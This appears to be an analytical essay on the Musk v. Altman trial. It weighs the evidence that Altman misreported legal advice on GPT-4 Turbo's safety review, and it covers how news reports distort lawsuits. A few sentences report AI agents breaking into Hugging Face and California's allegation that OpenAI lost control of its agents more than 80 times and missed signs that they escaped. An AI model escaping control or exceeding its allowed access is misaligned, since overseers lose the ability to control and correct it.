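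A court's decision to admit evidence is equally poor proof that the evidence is reliable. C. Paul Wazzan, Musk's damages expert, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value. He relied partly on a proposed 2017 division of shares that the founders never adopted and on Musk's stake in xAI. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the issue wasn't whether she agreed with him. She thought he had explained his method well enough for jurors to hear it, and that they should weigh the charge of cherry-picking themselves.

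### Stuart Russell's testimony

Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was Musk's expert on AI safety. He wanted to tell the jury that AI is powerful, that it poses substantial risks unless researchers learn to control it, that companies have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence anyway, and that the risks could become catastrophic.

OpenAI's lawyers objected that Russell had no opinion about OpenAI's own safety practices. Gonzalez Rogers still allowed his first three opinions, because they fitted Musk's theory that seeking profit had led OpenAI to break its charitable promises. The fourth opinion cited estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Musk's lawyers confirmed that Russell didn't adopt those estimates as his own, and Gonzalez Rogers ruled that an expert can't simply pass on what others have said. According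 to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*, she wouldn't let him use the word "extinction" in front of the jury.

Russell testified on 4 May at a rate of $5,000 an hour, according to *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Local News Matters quoted him as calling AI safety "an unsolved scientific problem" and warning that the money at stake "may lead to safety being a secondary consideration". When a lawyer asked whether the same incentives would apply to Musk if Tesla were developing such technology, Russell agreed that they would.

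Russell's testimony could reasonably raise a reader's starting estimate of how likely any leading AI company is to cut corners. It gives no reason to suspect OpenAI more than its competitors, and it can't show whether OpenAI gave in to the incentives he described. Leike said much less about the industry, but his few posts are better evidence of OpenAI's safety conduct because he had seen how the company treated one of its own safety teams. The jury heard from Russell and not from Leike, which makes sense in a trial about a charity and its money.

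### The judgment of 18 May 2026

The jury first had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. He had three years to bring his main claim, breach of charitable trust, and he filed it in August 2024, so the claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, the basis for it before August 2021.

OpenAI argued that the time to sue had run out because Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and the company set up its for-profit arm in 2019. Musk answered that the breach wasn't complete, or at least that he wasn't aware of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 removed the limits on investors' profits. According to the Daily Journal, Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to settle the question herself because the facts were in dispute.

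The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had filed both of his claims against OpenAI and its leaders too late. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust failed along with them. The judge said of the advisory finding, "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict" (Michigan Public, 2026). She also said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

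The jurors therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise to Musk. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that they also didn't reach OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which held that Musk had behaved too badly to deserve the court's help because he had tried to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business. Molo, whose side lost, had reason to play down the decision by calling it "technical", but the description is accurate.

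The finding implies that the jurors thought Musk had enough information about OpenAI's commercial turn by August 2021 to bring his claim, which makes it a little harder to argue that the company had hidden that turn from him. But they could have reached the same finding whether OpenAI tested its models carefully or carelessly, so the verdict isn't evidence either way about its safety conduct.

Serious safety failures could also have gone unexposed in three weeks of testimony. After Molo told the judge that AI could kill everyone, she warned that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She conceded, "There are risks, sure," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*. But lawyers with a fixed number of hours had little reason to spend many of them on a subject she had told them to avoid.

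An appeal is unlikely to settle what OpenAI did. Appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only when the findings are clearly wrong, and even if Musk won, the Ninth Circuit would probably send the case back to the trial court instead of deciding the facts itself.

The 18 May verdict was about a deadline, so it doesn't reduce the value of exhibits such as Brockman's journal as evidence. James Rubinowitz, who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, made a similar point about OpenAI's reputation when he told Piedmont Exedra that a ruling about a deadline "does not unburn what was burned" during the testimony.

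### Verdicts, settlements and findings

A jury verdict is better evidence when it reaches the merits. In another case, a jury found that Musk had defrauded Twitter's investors during his $44 billion purchase of the company. In June 2026, the judge considering his request to throw out the verdict said it was "readily apparent" that Musk was liable for two false statements, according to Law360's *Musk Fights Uphill To Toss Fraud Verdict Of Twitter Buyout*. The verdict is strong evidence that those two statements were false, but much weaker evidence about anything else Musk has said.

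A verdict that an AI company had negligently released a dangerous model would have the same limits. It would mean that the jurors thought negligence more likely than not in that one release. Jurors also don't normally give reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell which witnesses they believed. Someone who knew nothing about the case could learn a good deal from the verdict, but a reader who had already studied the evidence should adjust their view only a little further, because the jurors relied on much of the same material.

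A settlement is usually poor evidence of what happened before it. A company that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of winning at trial may still have good reason to settle. If the trial would cost it $10 million and losing would cost another $100 million, its expected cost is $20 million, so paying $15 million to end the case makes sense. Most settlements also include a clause in which the defendant admits nothing, and courts generally don't let anyone use a settlement to prove the underlying claim.

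A settlement can establish what a company has promised to do from then on. OpenAI's agreement with California works similarly, though it didn't end a lawsuit. Among other things, OpenAI agreed that directors of its for-profit company would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The agreement gives outsiders a specific promise to compare with the company's later conduct, such as its handling of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. It can't show how OpenAI handled safety and security questions before October 2025.

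A judge's written findings are generally the most useful of the three, because she has to explain which evidence persuaded her and a reader can check whether it supports her conclusion. Their weight depends on when she makes them. When Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, she called the question of whether a charitable trust existed a "toss-up", Law360 reported. She was predicting from incomplete evidence. Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic can't alter a deployed model deserves more trust because it came after the government had had five months to produce evidence against it.

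Federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to state her own findings of fact, and Law360 reported on the day of the verdict that Gonzalez Rogers would rule in writing. To dismiss Musk's claims as too late, she needs findings about what he knew and when, but not about how OpenAI tested its models.

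## One claim followed through the record: the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo

The jurors in *Musk v. Altman* heard about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, though they never had to decide how OpenAI handled safety. GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023, eleven days before its board fired Sam Altman. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), and that, as she understood it, this wasn't true.

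Nearly all the evidence for this allegation seems to come from Murati, though its appearance in an internal memo, a newspaper article and three depositions makes it look very well supported. Murati also testified that the model did go through the board.

### From a chat message to the witness stand

Murati had screenshots from Slack, the chat program OpenAI's staff used. In one of them, Altman passed on the legal department's view, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal article from March 2025. If the screenshot shows Altman's own message, it is excellent evidence that he made the statement. But the exact wording matters, and Windows Central doesn't quote it.

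Ilya Sutskever included Murati's screenshots in the 52-page memo he sent to the independent directors in 2023, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". "Jason" is Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel and is now its chief strategy officer. Sutskever later testified that the directors had asked him for supporting screenshots after several talks about Altman. They wanted examples of a problem they were already discussing, so the memo was not a neutral inquiry.

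The public learned of the allegation from the Journal. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi writes that, according to the newspaper, the head lawyer denied saying what Altman attributed to the legal department. It isn't clear from either summary whether the reporter heard this from Kwon, saw it in a screenshot or learned it from Murati. The blogger presumes, without inside information, that Murati was a source for the article.

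In October 2025, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy questioned Sutskever about this part of his memo. He confirmed that all the screenshots in it came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. Eddy asked whether Kwon had really been disturbed by his discussions with Altman. "I got this information from Mira, and I believed it," Sutskever answered. He said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. He had once thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but said he now realised he had only "secondhand knowledge".

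Despite that concession, Sutskever didn't withdraw the accusation, and he said he had learned no new facts that changed his view. He did say he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and he called second-hand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". His answers don't make Murati's account any stronger or weaker, but he no longer counts as a second witness.

Jurors watched Murati's own deposition on 6 May 2026. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department, she said "No" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She had checked with Kwon and confirmed that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", a difference she called a "misalignment". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. Peters doesn't name the model, but it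 is almost certainly GPT-4 Turbo because the other details closely match Sutskever's memo.

Tasha McCauley, a director in 2023, did name GPT-4 Turbo in her deposition. She said Altman had wrongly claimed that the legal department had told him the model needed no review, according to the Business Insider article reprinted by Sarkari Forms. She also recalled an email from Sutskever with "dozens of pages of examples" of chaos and lies, which must be his memo or something very like it. Nothing in the article suggests that she heard Altman make the claim or asked Kwon about it.

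Altman testified in person on 12 May. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, and he said, "I believe so," then changed his answer to yes. When Molo brought up McCauley's description of a "toxic culture of lying", Altman said he had not heard her testimony. Harrison Dupré's *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination* covers these exchanges but reports no answer from Altman about the legal department.

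Altman's general assurance is almost no evidence either way, since honest and dishonest executives would be about equally likely to give it. A narrower question, such as what Kwon had told him about GPT-4 Turbo and when, would have required a specific answer that a message could contradict. Molo may have asked such a question and reporters left it out.

Kwon doesn't appear to have given any public testimony about the episode. Only he and Altman know first-hand what Kwon told Altman.

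| Source | Who speaks | Saw or heard the exchange? | Sworn? | Cross-examined about it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack screenshots, 2023 | Apparently Altman, writing to Murati | Yes | No | No |
| Memo to the directors, 2023 | Sutskever | No | No | Later, at his deposition |
| Wall Street Journal article, March 2025 | A reporter | No | No | No |
| Deposition, October 2025 | Sutskever | No | Yes | Yes, by OpenAI's lawyer |
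| Video deposition, shown 6 May 2026 | Murati | She heard Altman's claim and Kwon's account, but apparently not what Kwon had told Altman | Yes | OpenAI's lawyers had the chance; Peters reports no such questions |
| Video deposition, shown the same week | McCauley | Apparently not | Yes | OpenAI's lawyers had the chance; no questions reported |
| Trial testimony, 12 May 2026 | Altman | Yes | Yes | Yes on his honesty; no answer reported on this statement |
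| None public | Kwon | He knows what he told Altman and Murati | No | No |

### Four claims in one

"Altman lied about the safety review" combines several claims, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Claim | Sources that bear on it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Altman made the statement | Murati's testimony and screenshots | Strong |
| The statement was false | Murati's report of what Kwon told her; perhaps the denial in the Journal | Moderate |
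| Altman knew it was false | Other occasions on which he allegedly misreported people's views | Weak |
| GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review | Murati's testimony that it didn't | Good evidence against the claim |

The numbers in the rest of this section are invented, like the earlier ones. Readers can change any they disagree with and see how that affects the result.

Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent probability that Altman made the statement. If he did, there might be a 60 percent chance that Murati would give sworn testimony about it that matched her screenshots. If he didn't, the chance might be 2 percent, because she would have had to misread the messages badly or forge them, and OpenAI presumably has the originals. The testimony is then 30 times as likely if he made the statement as if he didn't, which raises the reader's probability to 88 percent.

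OpenAI's conduct adds a little to the evidence. In the published parts of Sutskever's deposition, Eddy challenged what Sutskever knew about the episode but never suggested that Altman hadn't said it. The press accounts of the trial don't mention a denial from Altman either. Lawyers have other reasons not to dispute a damaging message, so a likelihood ratio of 2 seems generous enough. That brings the reader's probability to 94 percent.

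It is harder to judge whether the statement was false, because Murati didn't witness everything that could make it true. She knew what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she inferred that nobody in the legal department had told Altman what he claimed. Kwon might have said something conditional that Altman heard as a yes, or might have changed his mind between the two conversations. Another lawyer might have given Altman the advice. Murati's remark that the two men's accounts were "not the same thing" fits all of these possibilities. Her "No" is firmer, but she was answering a question about her understanding.

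The descriptions of Altman's statement also differ. In Peters's account, the legal department had "determined" that the model didn't need review, while the heading in Sutskever's memo refers to "Jason's Opinion". A department can decide something without involving its head, so Kwon's denial would count for less if Altman had written "legal says it's fine" than if he had written "Jason says it's fine".

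Eddy seems to have been interested in this gap when she asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time. Sutskever couldn't remember Kwon's title. Eddy's question isn't evidence that Kwon had changed jobs by then. But if he had, someone else was running the legal department, and both Altman and Kwon could have been telling the truth.

On the other side, Murati was the person who most needed the right answer. She asked the lawyer she evidently thought could give it, and came away believing Altman's version was wrong. She heard Kwon's tone and the rest of the conversation, which outsiders can't. She now runs a competitor of OpenAI, Thinking Machines Lab, so she has some reason to make Altman look bad. But she also criticised the board's decision to fire him and testified that the company had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", which someone trying to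 discredit him wouldn't volunteer.

### Counting Murati once

If we now assume that Altman did make the statement, we can start again with a 20 percent chance that it was false. If it was false, there might be an 80 percent chance that Murati would check and report a conflict with Kwon's account. If it was true, there might still be a 10 percent chance of such a report, for one of the innocent reasons above. Her testimony therefore has a ratio of 8, which raises the probability that the statement was false to 67 percent.

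A careless reader might give the same ratio of 8 to everyone who repeats the allegation.

| Source | Ratio if it were independent | Ratio after counting Murati | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati's deposition | 8 | 8 | She spoke to both men |
| Sutskever's memo | 8 | 1.2 | Murati was already giving this account in 2023 |
| Sutskever's deposition | 8 | 1 | He confirmed that he was relying on her |
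| McCauley's deposition | 8 | 1.1 | She may have learned something from another source |
| The Journal's article | 8 | 1.1 | The reporter may have spoken to Kwon |
| All five multiplied | 32,768 | about 11.6 | |
| Probability that the statement was false | 99.99% | about 74% | |

The four extra sources raise the probability from 67 to 74 percent, and about half of that increase comes from the memo's date. Murati testified long after the events, when she could have misremembered Kwon's answer or come to see a vague disagreement as a lie. The memo makes this less likely, because Sutskever recorded her version in the same year as the events. It doesn't reduce the chance that she misunderstood Kwon in the first place.

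Sutskever was a senior scientist who had worked with Altman for years, and McCauley was a director with a duty to look into such things. They may not have repeated the story unless it fitted what they knew of him, which is some reason to give their belief more weight than ratios of 1.2 and 1.1. But Sutskever had checked little of what Murati told him. It is harder to tell how carefully McCauley judged the story, and a reader who gave her testimony a ratio of 2 would reach 84 percent.

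Outsiders couldn't easily have noticed how much the board's evidence depended on Mira Murati. Helen Toner, another director, said in a 2024 podcast that executives had given the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative", which sounds like several accusers. At trial, she named Murati and Sutskever as the people who supplied the board's documentation, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an automated summary of a Verge report. Sutskever said he got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. In thezvi's reading of the Journal article, the directors said so little in 2023 largely because they were protecting her. That reason is understandable, but their silence hid the board's reliance on her from people trying to judge the firing.

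Only the Journal's report of the lawyer's denial might deserve much more weight. If Kwon himself told the reporter that he had never said such a thing, his statement would be unsworn but independent of Murati's memory. Its ratio would then be perhaps 3 instead of 1.1, which would raise the reader's probability to about 89 percent. If the reporter found the denial in Murati's material, it has already been counted.

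The result still depends most on the choice of 10 percent. A reader who thinks lawyers at a fast-moving company often give different answers to different executives might choose 30 percent, which would lower the table's 74 percent to 49 percent. Someone who thinks such mix-ups are rare and chooses 5 percent would get 85 percent.

### Did Altman know?

Sutskever's heading begins with "Lying", which implies that Altman knew the statement was false. Murati's answer that Altman wasn't telling the truth could mean that he lied, or only that he was wrong.

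One good reason to doubt that this was a deliberate lie is that Murati could easily catch it by asking Kwon, which she did. People in the Lyon card experiment told far fewer lies that could be exposed than lies they could deny. But an executive in a hurry might bet that a busy colleague wouldn't check. With no other information, even odds between a lie and a mistake seem fair.

Other episodes make a lie more likely. According to thezvi's summary of the Journal article, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, but McCauley had not said this. Altman also said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. In both cases, as with the legal department, he allegedly claimed support from someone who wasn't in the conversation. These accounts come through Sutskever, McCauley and Toner, so they don't obviously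 depend on Murati.

These accounts come from people who voted to remove Altman, and through a blogger who has argued since 2023 that he deserved it. A bigger problem is that carelessness would produce the same pattern. If Altman often hears agreement where there was none, he would misreport the positions of McCauley, the safety board and the lawyers without meaning to deceive anyone. The pattern therefore supports a likelihood ratio of about 2 at most, which raises the probability that Altman knew the statement was false, assuming it was false, from 50 to 67 percent.

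Each of these probabilities is conditional on the one before it, so we have to multiply them. The chance that Altman made a false statement to Murati is 94 percent of 74 percent, or about 70 percent. The chance that he made it knowing it was false is two thirds of that, or about 46 percent. A reader who accepts all these numbers should therefore believe that he probably misinformed her but be unsure whether he lied.

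### Did the model skip the review?

Murati's testimony is also the best evidence about whether the review took place, but here it suggests that it did. She said that she made sure the model went through the board. She had a motive to say so, since a chief technology officer would share the blame for a missing review. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that she would testify to this if the review took place and a 15 percent chance if it didn't. Her testimony would then be a quarter as likely if the review was skipped, and a reader who started with a 20 percent belief that it was skipped would lower that to about 6 percent.

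Nobody else on the list contradicts Murati. Sutskever didn't know, and McCauley's reported testimony was about what Altman said, not what the board did. thezvi's *OpenAI #12* assumes that GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review, and calls "the decision not to go through the safety board" in this case "not crazy". But he wrote it a year before jurors heard Murati. A critic of OpenAI who trusts her about Altman's remark needs a good reason to distrust her on this point.

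Her testimony doesn't establish how carefully the board reviewed the model, or whether it did so before OpenAI announced it. "Went through" also doesn't establish that the board was satisfied.

The episode is evidence that one executive insisted on a safeguard that another may have been willing to skip. That willingness is uncertain because telling a colleague that a review isn't required is different from opposing one. Murati described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related" and gave the episode as an example of how he made her job harder. In Peters's account, she did not accuse OpenAI of releasing an unsafe model.

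Whether or not Altman was honest, OpenAI's process had a weak point if a major model's review could depend on his account of what the lawyers had said. How serious that weakness was depends on the DSB's rules at the time. If every new model had to go before the DSB, nobody should have needed a legal opinion, and Murati was only enforcing the rule when she insisted on review. If lawyers decided case by case, a less careful executive could have let the model skip review on Altman's word.

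### Records that would settle it

The DSB's file would settle whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. It should show when the DSB received the model, what it examined and what it decided. OpenAI also knows when customers first got access. A Rule 30(b)(6) deposition could require a company representative to testify to all of this. The Journal, as summarised by Windows Central, calls the DSB a "joint" safety board, which may mean that Microsoft took part and has copies. Minutes of the board of directors would be much less useful, because they would record only what the directors heard about the review.

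The original Slack message, with the messages around it, would be enough to check Altman's statement. Lawyers in the case collected some of his conversations with Murati. A text exchange from the days after his firing became evidence, according to Fortune (2026). He asked whether things were going well or badly, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad."

Kwon's messages to Altman and Murati would help show whether the statement was false, as would the messages of any other lawyer who worked on the launch and the date Kwon stopped being general counsel. One of Murati's screenshots may already contain Kwon's answer in his own words. Kwon could also testify, although OpenAI might object that his conversations with Altman were privileged legal advice. That possible objection is one reason not to infer much from his absence from the public record.

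The hardest part to settle is what Altman knew. A message in which Kwon told him that the model had to go before the board, sent an hour before Altman told Murati the opposite, would nearly prove that Altman lied. A note in which another company lawyer advised that no review was needed would clear him. But if Altman and Kwon only talked about it, the only evidence would be what two colleagues remember of a short conversation in 2023.

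## How news reports mix these documents up

Few people will read Mira Murati's deposition. Most people who know about the GPT-4 Turbo dispute learned of it from a news report, often one that summarised another news report, and the claim can change at each step. This is partly because some reporters are careless, but also because defamation law makes court filings safe to repeat, the complaint is both the first document in a lawsuit and the most quotable, and reporters can truthfully write "court documents show" about almost anything in the file.

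The phrase "court documents" could refer to a judge's finding, an old email or an accusation by a competitor. It can also make one source look like two. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued five AI developers, and their complaint cited newspapers and broadcasters for the incidents it described. If a reporter covering the complaint attributed those incidents to "court documents", a reader who remembered the original stories might think a court had confirmed them.

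### Why filings are safe to repeat

In American defamation law, someone who repeats a false and damaging accusation is generally as liable as the person who first made it. A newspaper therefore risks liability if it prints a former employee's claim that an executive lied about a safety test. If the same claim appears in a court filing, the fair report privilege removes most of that risk. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, the privilege covers a report of an official proceeding that is "accurate and complete or a fair abridgement", according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The privilege at first covered only what people said in open court, and its scope still varies by state.

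California law can protect a news report from a defamation claim if it accurately describes a court filing, even if the filing is wrong. Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1724. Fair and True Reporting Privilege* (2025), a model jury instruction, requires the report to be "fair and true" to the proceeding, whatever the reporter's motive. Rulings quoted in the instruction forgive small errors if the story captures the "gist or sting" of what somebody said in court, and they don't hold journalists to the accuracy of "a professional law reporter or a trained lawyer". That is sensible in a defamation case, because an accusation hurts Altman's reputation about equally whether an article calls the document a brief or a declaration. But a reader weighing the evidence needs to know which it was, and the law gives journalists little reason to get it right.

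Courts have disagreed about whether the fair report privilege covers new complaints. The Restatement excludes a complaint on which no judge has yet acted, partly to stop people from suing just to publicise an accusation safely and then dropping the case. California's jury instruction quotes that limit, although the state's statute covers anything said in the course of a judicial proceeding. New Jersey's Supreme Court extended the privilege to new complaints if the report is "full, fair and accurate", according to FindLaw.

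The concern raised in the Restatement is reasonable, but a dropped suit doesn't prove that the plaintiff filed it for publicity. Musk withdrew his first case against OpenAI in June 2024, less than four months after filing it, then filed a federal case that August and took it to a verdict.

### Which parts of a lawsuit reach the news

Complaints also get more news coverage than later stages of a case. H/Advisors' *When Lawsuits Make Headlines* (2025) examines 1,578 articles that Bloomberg, The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal published in 2022 and 2023 about 785 cases involving companies. Initial filings made up 33 percent of the coverage, far more than defendants' responses, settlements or rulings. Seventy-seven percent of the articles quoted a legal filing, but only 45 percent of defendants were quoted on the record. Headlines named both sides 46 percent of the time, only the defendant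 42 percent and only the plaintiff 7 percent.

These percentages are rough. H/Advisors sells advice on handling publicity during lawsuits, so it has a reason to tell companies that the first day matters. Its chart of articles by court adds up to more than 5,700, not 1,578. The firm also tells clients to make their filings "media-ready", so a striking sentence in a complaint may be written for reporters as much as for the judge.

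*Local news of civil litigation* (Kritzer and Drechsel, 2012) supports the main finding. It found that local television reported the start of a case much more often than its end. The endings it did report were usually settlements, and the few stories about verdicts didn't strongly favour either side. Kritzer and Drechsel suggest that viewers who hear about many suits but few results may conclude that most suits have no merit, when most of those cases end in a settlement or ruling that nobody broadcasts.

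National magazines, by contrast, made plaintiffs look more successful than they were. MacCoun's *Media Reporting of Jury Verdicts* (2005) describes a study in which he and Daniel Bailis read 249 articles on injury suits and similar cases, published between 1980 and 1990 in *Time*, *Newsweek*, *Fortune*, *Forbes* and *Business Week*. Plaintiffs won 85 percent of the trials the magazines reported, but between 27 and 55 percent in various sets of court data from around that period. The median award was $1.75 million in the magazines and $51,000 in a sample of state courts. Product liability cases, in which someone blames a manufacturer for an injury, made up 49 percent of the coverage but only 4 percent of filings.

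Garber and Bower's *Newspaper Coverage of Automotive Product Liability Verdicts* starts with the verdicts and then looks for articles about them. This avoids the objection that magazines simply picked important cases, which plaintiffs might win more often. In cases against car makers between 1983 and 1996, there were 259 verdicts for the manufacturer and 67 for plaintiffs, who therefore won about a fifth of the trials. Several dozen newspapers printed almost nothing about any of the verdicts for the manufacturer, so someone who relied on newspapers would hardly have known that manufacturers ever won.

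The Center for Justice & Democracy's *Online Media Mislead Readers About Jury Awards, Report Says* describes a later count that found a similar imbalance online. An 80-day search of Google News and 25 popular blogs turned up more than 50 articles on injury cases, with six plaintiff victories for every defence victory. The sample is small, and the center is an advocacy group that opposes limits on injury suits.

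MacCoun doubts that corporate influence is behind the pattern. He thinks a few enormous awards among many modest ones, plus people's attraction to extreme and dramatic stories, can explain most of it. If he is right, coverage of suits against AI companies should show the same bias without anyone intending it. Newspapers everywhere reported the defendants' win in *Musk v. Altman*, but that case is a poor guide to coverage of others because it involved two famous men fighting over one of the world's most valuable companies. A less prominent case could be dismissed without any coverage while articles about the complaint stay online, and a reader who found only those articles wouldn't learn how the case ended.

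### Whether "allegedly" works

Careful reporters attach "alleged" to unproven claims. How much this helps depends on whether one measures what readers believe or how they feel about the accused.

Baum, Rabovsky and colleagues (2018), in *Clear judgments based on unclear evidence*, showed 32 German participants photographs of strangers while a recording described something each person had done. Some descriptions were neutral. Negative ones were either stated as fact ("He bullied his apprentice") or qualified with words such as "allegedly" or "people say". Afterward, participants rated how likable each stranger was and judged whether they saw the person as negative or neutral. The negative descriptions strongly affected both judgments, and the qualifier made hardly any difference. A second experiment found the same for both bad and good deeds.

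The qualifiers may have been too weak. When 38 other people rated how trustworthy the sentences were on an 11-point scale, the qualified ones scored 5.70 and the plain ones only 6.65. Trust in the plain sentences was already limited, so adding "allegedly" couldn't lower it much. *Emotional news affects social judgments independent of perceived media credibility* (Baum and Abdel Rahman, 2020) used a much larger contrast in credibility. Thirty participants saw headlines about strangers on the web pages of well-known German news outlets, some of which Germans rated as very credible and others as not credible at all. They judged the strangers almost equally harshly after a negative headline from either kind of outlet.

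Hedged wording affects how much readers believe a claim. *Epistemic language in news headlines affects readers' perceptions of objectivity* reports six studies in which adults read headlines saying, for example, that tortoise breeders either "believe" or "know" that tortoises are becoming more popular as pets. Participants rated the "believe" versions less likely to be true.

These results are compatible if a hedge makes people less sure of a claim but does little to improve their opinion of the accused. None of the experiments involved a company or a lawsuit, and participants judged strangers' faces knowing only a sentence or two about each person. Someone who already knows a lot about OpenAI may be less easily swayed. Still, a reader who sensibly gives a bare allegation a likelihood ratio of 1.5 can end up disliking the company as much as if a jury had confirmed it, and then let that dislike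 affect how they judge the next allegation.

### Five errors in coverage of OpenAI

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an unsworn brief, and one of them, Todor Markov, added a sworn declaration. Several outlets got the type of document wrong. Reuters' *Group of ex-OpenAI employees back Musk's lawsuit to halt OpenAI restructure* (2025) reports that they "filed a legal brief", although they had only asked for permission to file one.

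| Article | The brief | Markov's statement | Note of the judge's refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman, in *Fortune* | A request that the judge still had to accept | A three-page declaration | None by October 2026 |
| The Decoder | Already "submitted" | An affidavit included with the filing | None by July 2026 |
| Futurism | Contains statements from all twelve | "His portion" of the brief, later "his declaration" | None by November 2025 |

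Futurism's version misleadingly makes Markov's sworn statement look like part of a lawyer's argument. It also suggests that eleven other people each gave their own statement, when they all signed a single text. The Decoder's use of "affidavit" is a minor error, since lying in an affidavit or a sworn declaration can be a crime.

The articles' lack of updates is a more serious problem. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused the brief on 1 May 2025, less than three weeks after they appeared. The outlets may have covered the refusal separately, but someone who finds The Decoder's or Futurism's article through a search would reasonably assume that the brief became part of the case. Goldman's readers at least know that it might not have been accepted. The refusal was easy to miss because it was in a footnote to an order on which of Musk's claims would survive.

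A second error merges two events. In the Business Insider article reprinted by Sarkari Forms, Tasha McCauley testifies that Altman misreported the lawyers' view of whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review "before its launch in India". The India release, as Rosie Campbell described it, involved Microsoft and an earlier version of GPT-4. Either McCauley or the reporter may have confused the two, and only her transcript would show which. Campbell said the India release went ahead without review, while Murati said GPT-4 Turbo did go through the board. The merged account implies that Altman misstated the legal advice and the same model then reached the public unreviewed. The reprint doesn't show whether Business Insider has since corrected the original.

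Two reports of the same testimony can also disagree about whom a witness was accusing. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), published the day after jurors watched Murati's deposition, reported that she said Altman was "creating chaos". Five days later, an article published by Bloomberg Government reported that she recalled Musk "creating chaos" among top executives.

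The first version is very probably right, because it puts the phrase next to Murati's complaint that Altman told different people opposite things, and because Musk had left OpenAI's board more than five years before the firing she was asked about. Bloomberg's article was mainly about Altman's testimony and gave Murati only two sentences. Bloomberg updated it with more from Altman, but the sentence about Musk was still there two days later. Anyone relying on that article would have counted Murati as a witness to Musk's management, though she may have said nothing about it.

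The most damaging errors for judging safety conduct reverse what happened. Harrison Dupré wrote in Futurism that, according to Murati, Altman had told her the company's lawyers had agreed that a new model could "bypass an internal safety board". Harrison Dupré then rephrased this as permission to "leapfrog over certain safety protocols". A careful reader can see that both sentences are about what Altman said, but "bypass" and "leapfrog" leave the impression that the model skipped its review, and neither sentence mentions Murati's testimony that she made sure it didn't. A person or a chatbot asked to shorten the passage to one line could easily write that OpenAI bypassed its safety board. Harrison Dupré was working from The Verge's report of the deposition, so that line would be at least three steps away from what Murati said.

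The last error misstates the outcome of a case. Good Morning America's *Court dismisses Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman and OpenAI* (2026) correctly explains that the jury found Musk had brought his claims too late, but the page's web address contains the words "found not guilty". Nobody had charged Altman with a crime, and the jurors never decided whether he had broken a promise to Musk. Perhaps an editor wrote the first headline in a hurry and later corrected it but left the address alone, since changing an address can break links to the page. Most readers won't notice, but addresses appear in link lists and search results, where someone may see the words without the article.

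Five examples can't show how common such errors are, and these don't all favour one side. The web address makes Altman look better and the Bloomberg sentence makes Musk look worse, while the merged story and the talk of bypassing make OpenAI look worse than the testimony does.

### A better report, and the case for speed

Smalley, who covered California's suit for the news site The Record, avoided most of these problems. The headline describes the state as "alleging deception and recklessness". On the most important number, she wrote that the lawsuit "alleges OpenAI officials told" the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control, which separates the state's accusation from the company's own disclosure. She also linked to the complaint. OpenAI hadn't answered her before publication, so she used a statement it had given to CNBC and cited the source.

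Even so, Smalley left out one hedge when reporting that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI "ignored obvious signs" that its agents had escaped. In one passage of the complaint, the state's lawyers wrote the less damning "ignored or missed". Readers may get a stronger claim than the lawyers wrote, even when it is correctly attributed.

Journalists have good reason to publish allegations before anyone has tested them. California's case may take years, and if newspapers had to verify every allegation first, the public might not learn until it ended that OpenAI had reportedly lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Brooks Pierce, a law firm, argues that making reporters confirm what official sources tell them would "severely hamper reporting on government activities". It adds that defendants could threaten defamation suits to deter coverage of important cases. The Digital Media Law Project's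 *Fair Report Privilege* likewise calls proving everything in official documents and proceedings an "overwhelming burden".

Early publicity can also lead to more evidence. After excerpts from Greg Brockman's journal emerged in Musk's case, copyright lawyers demanded the journal. They might have found the excerpts without the press, but other people who could add evidence, such as former employees with documents, often don't read dockets and may learn of a case only from the news.

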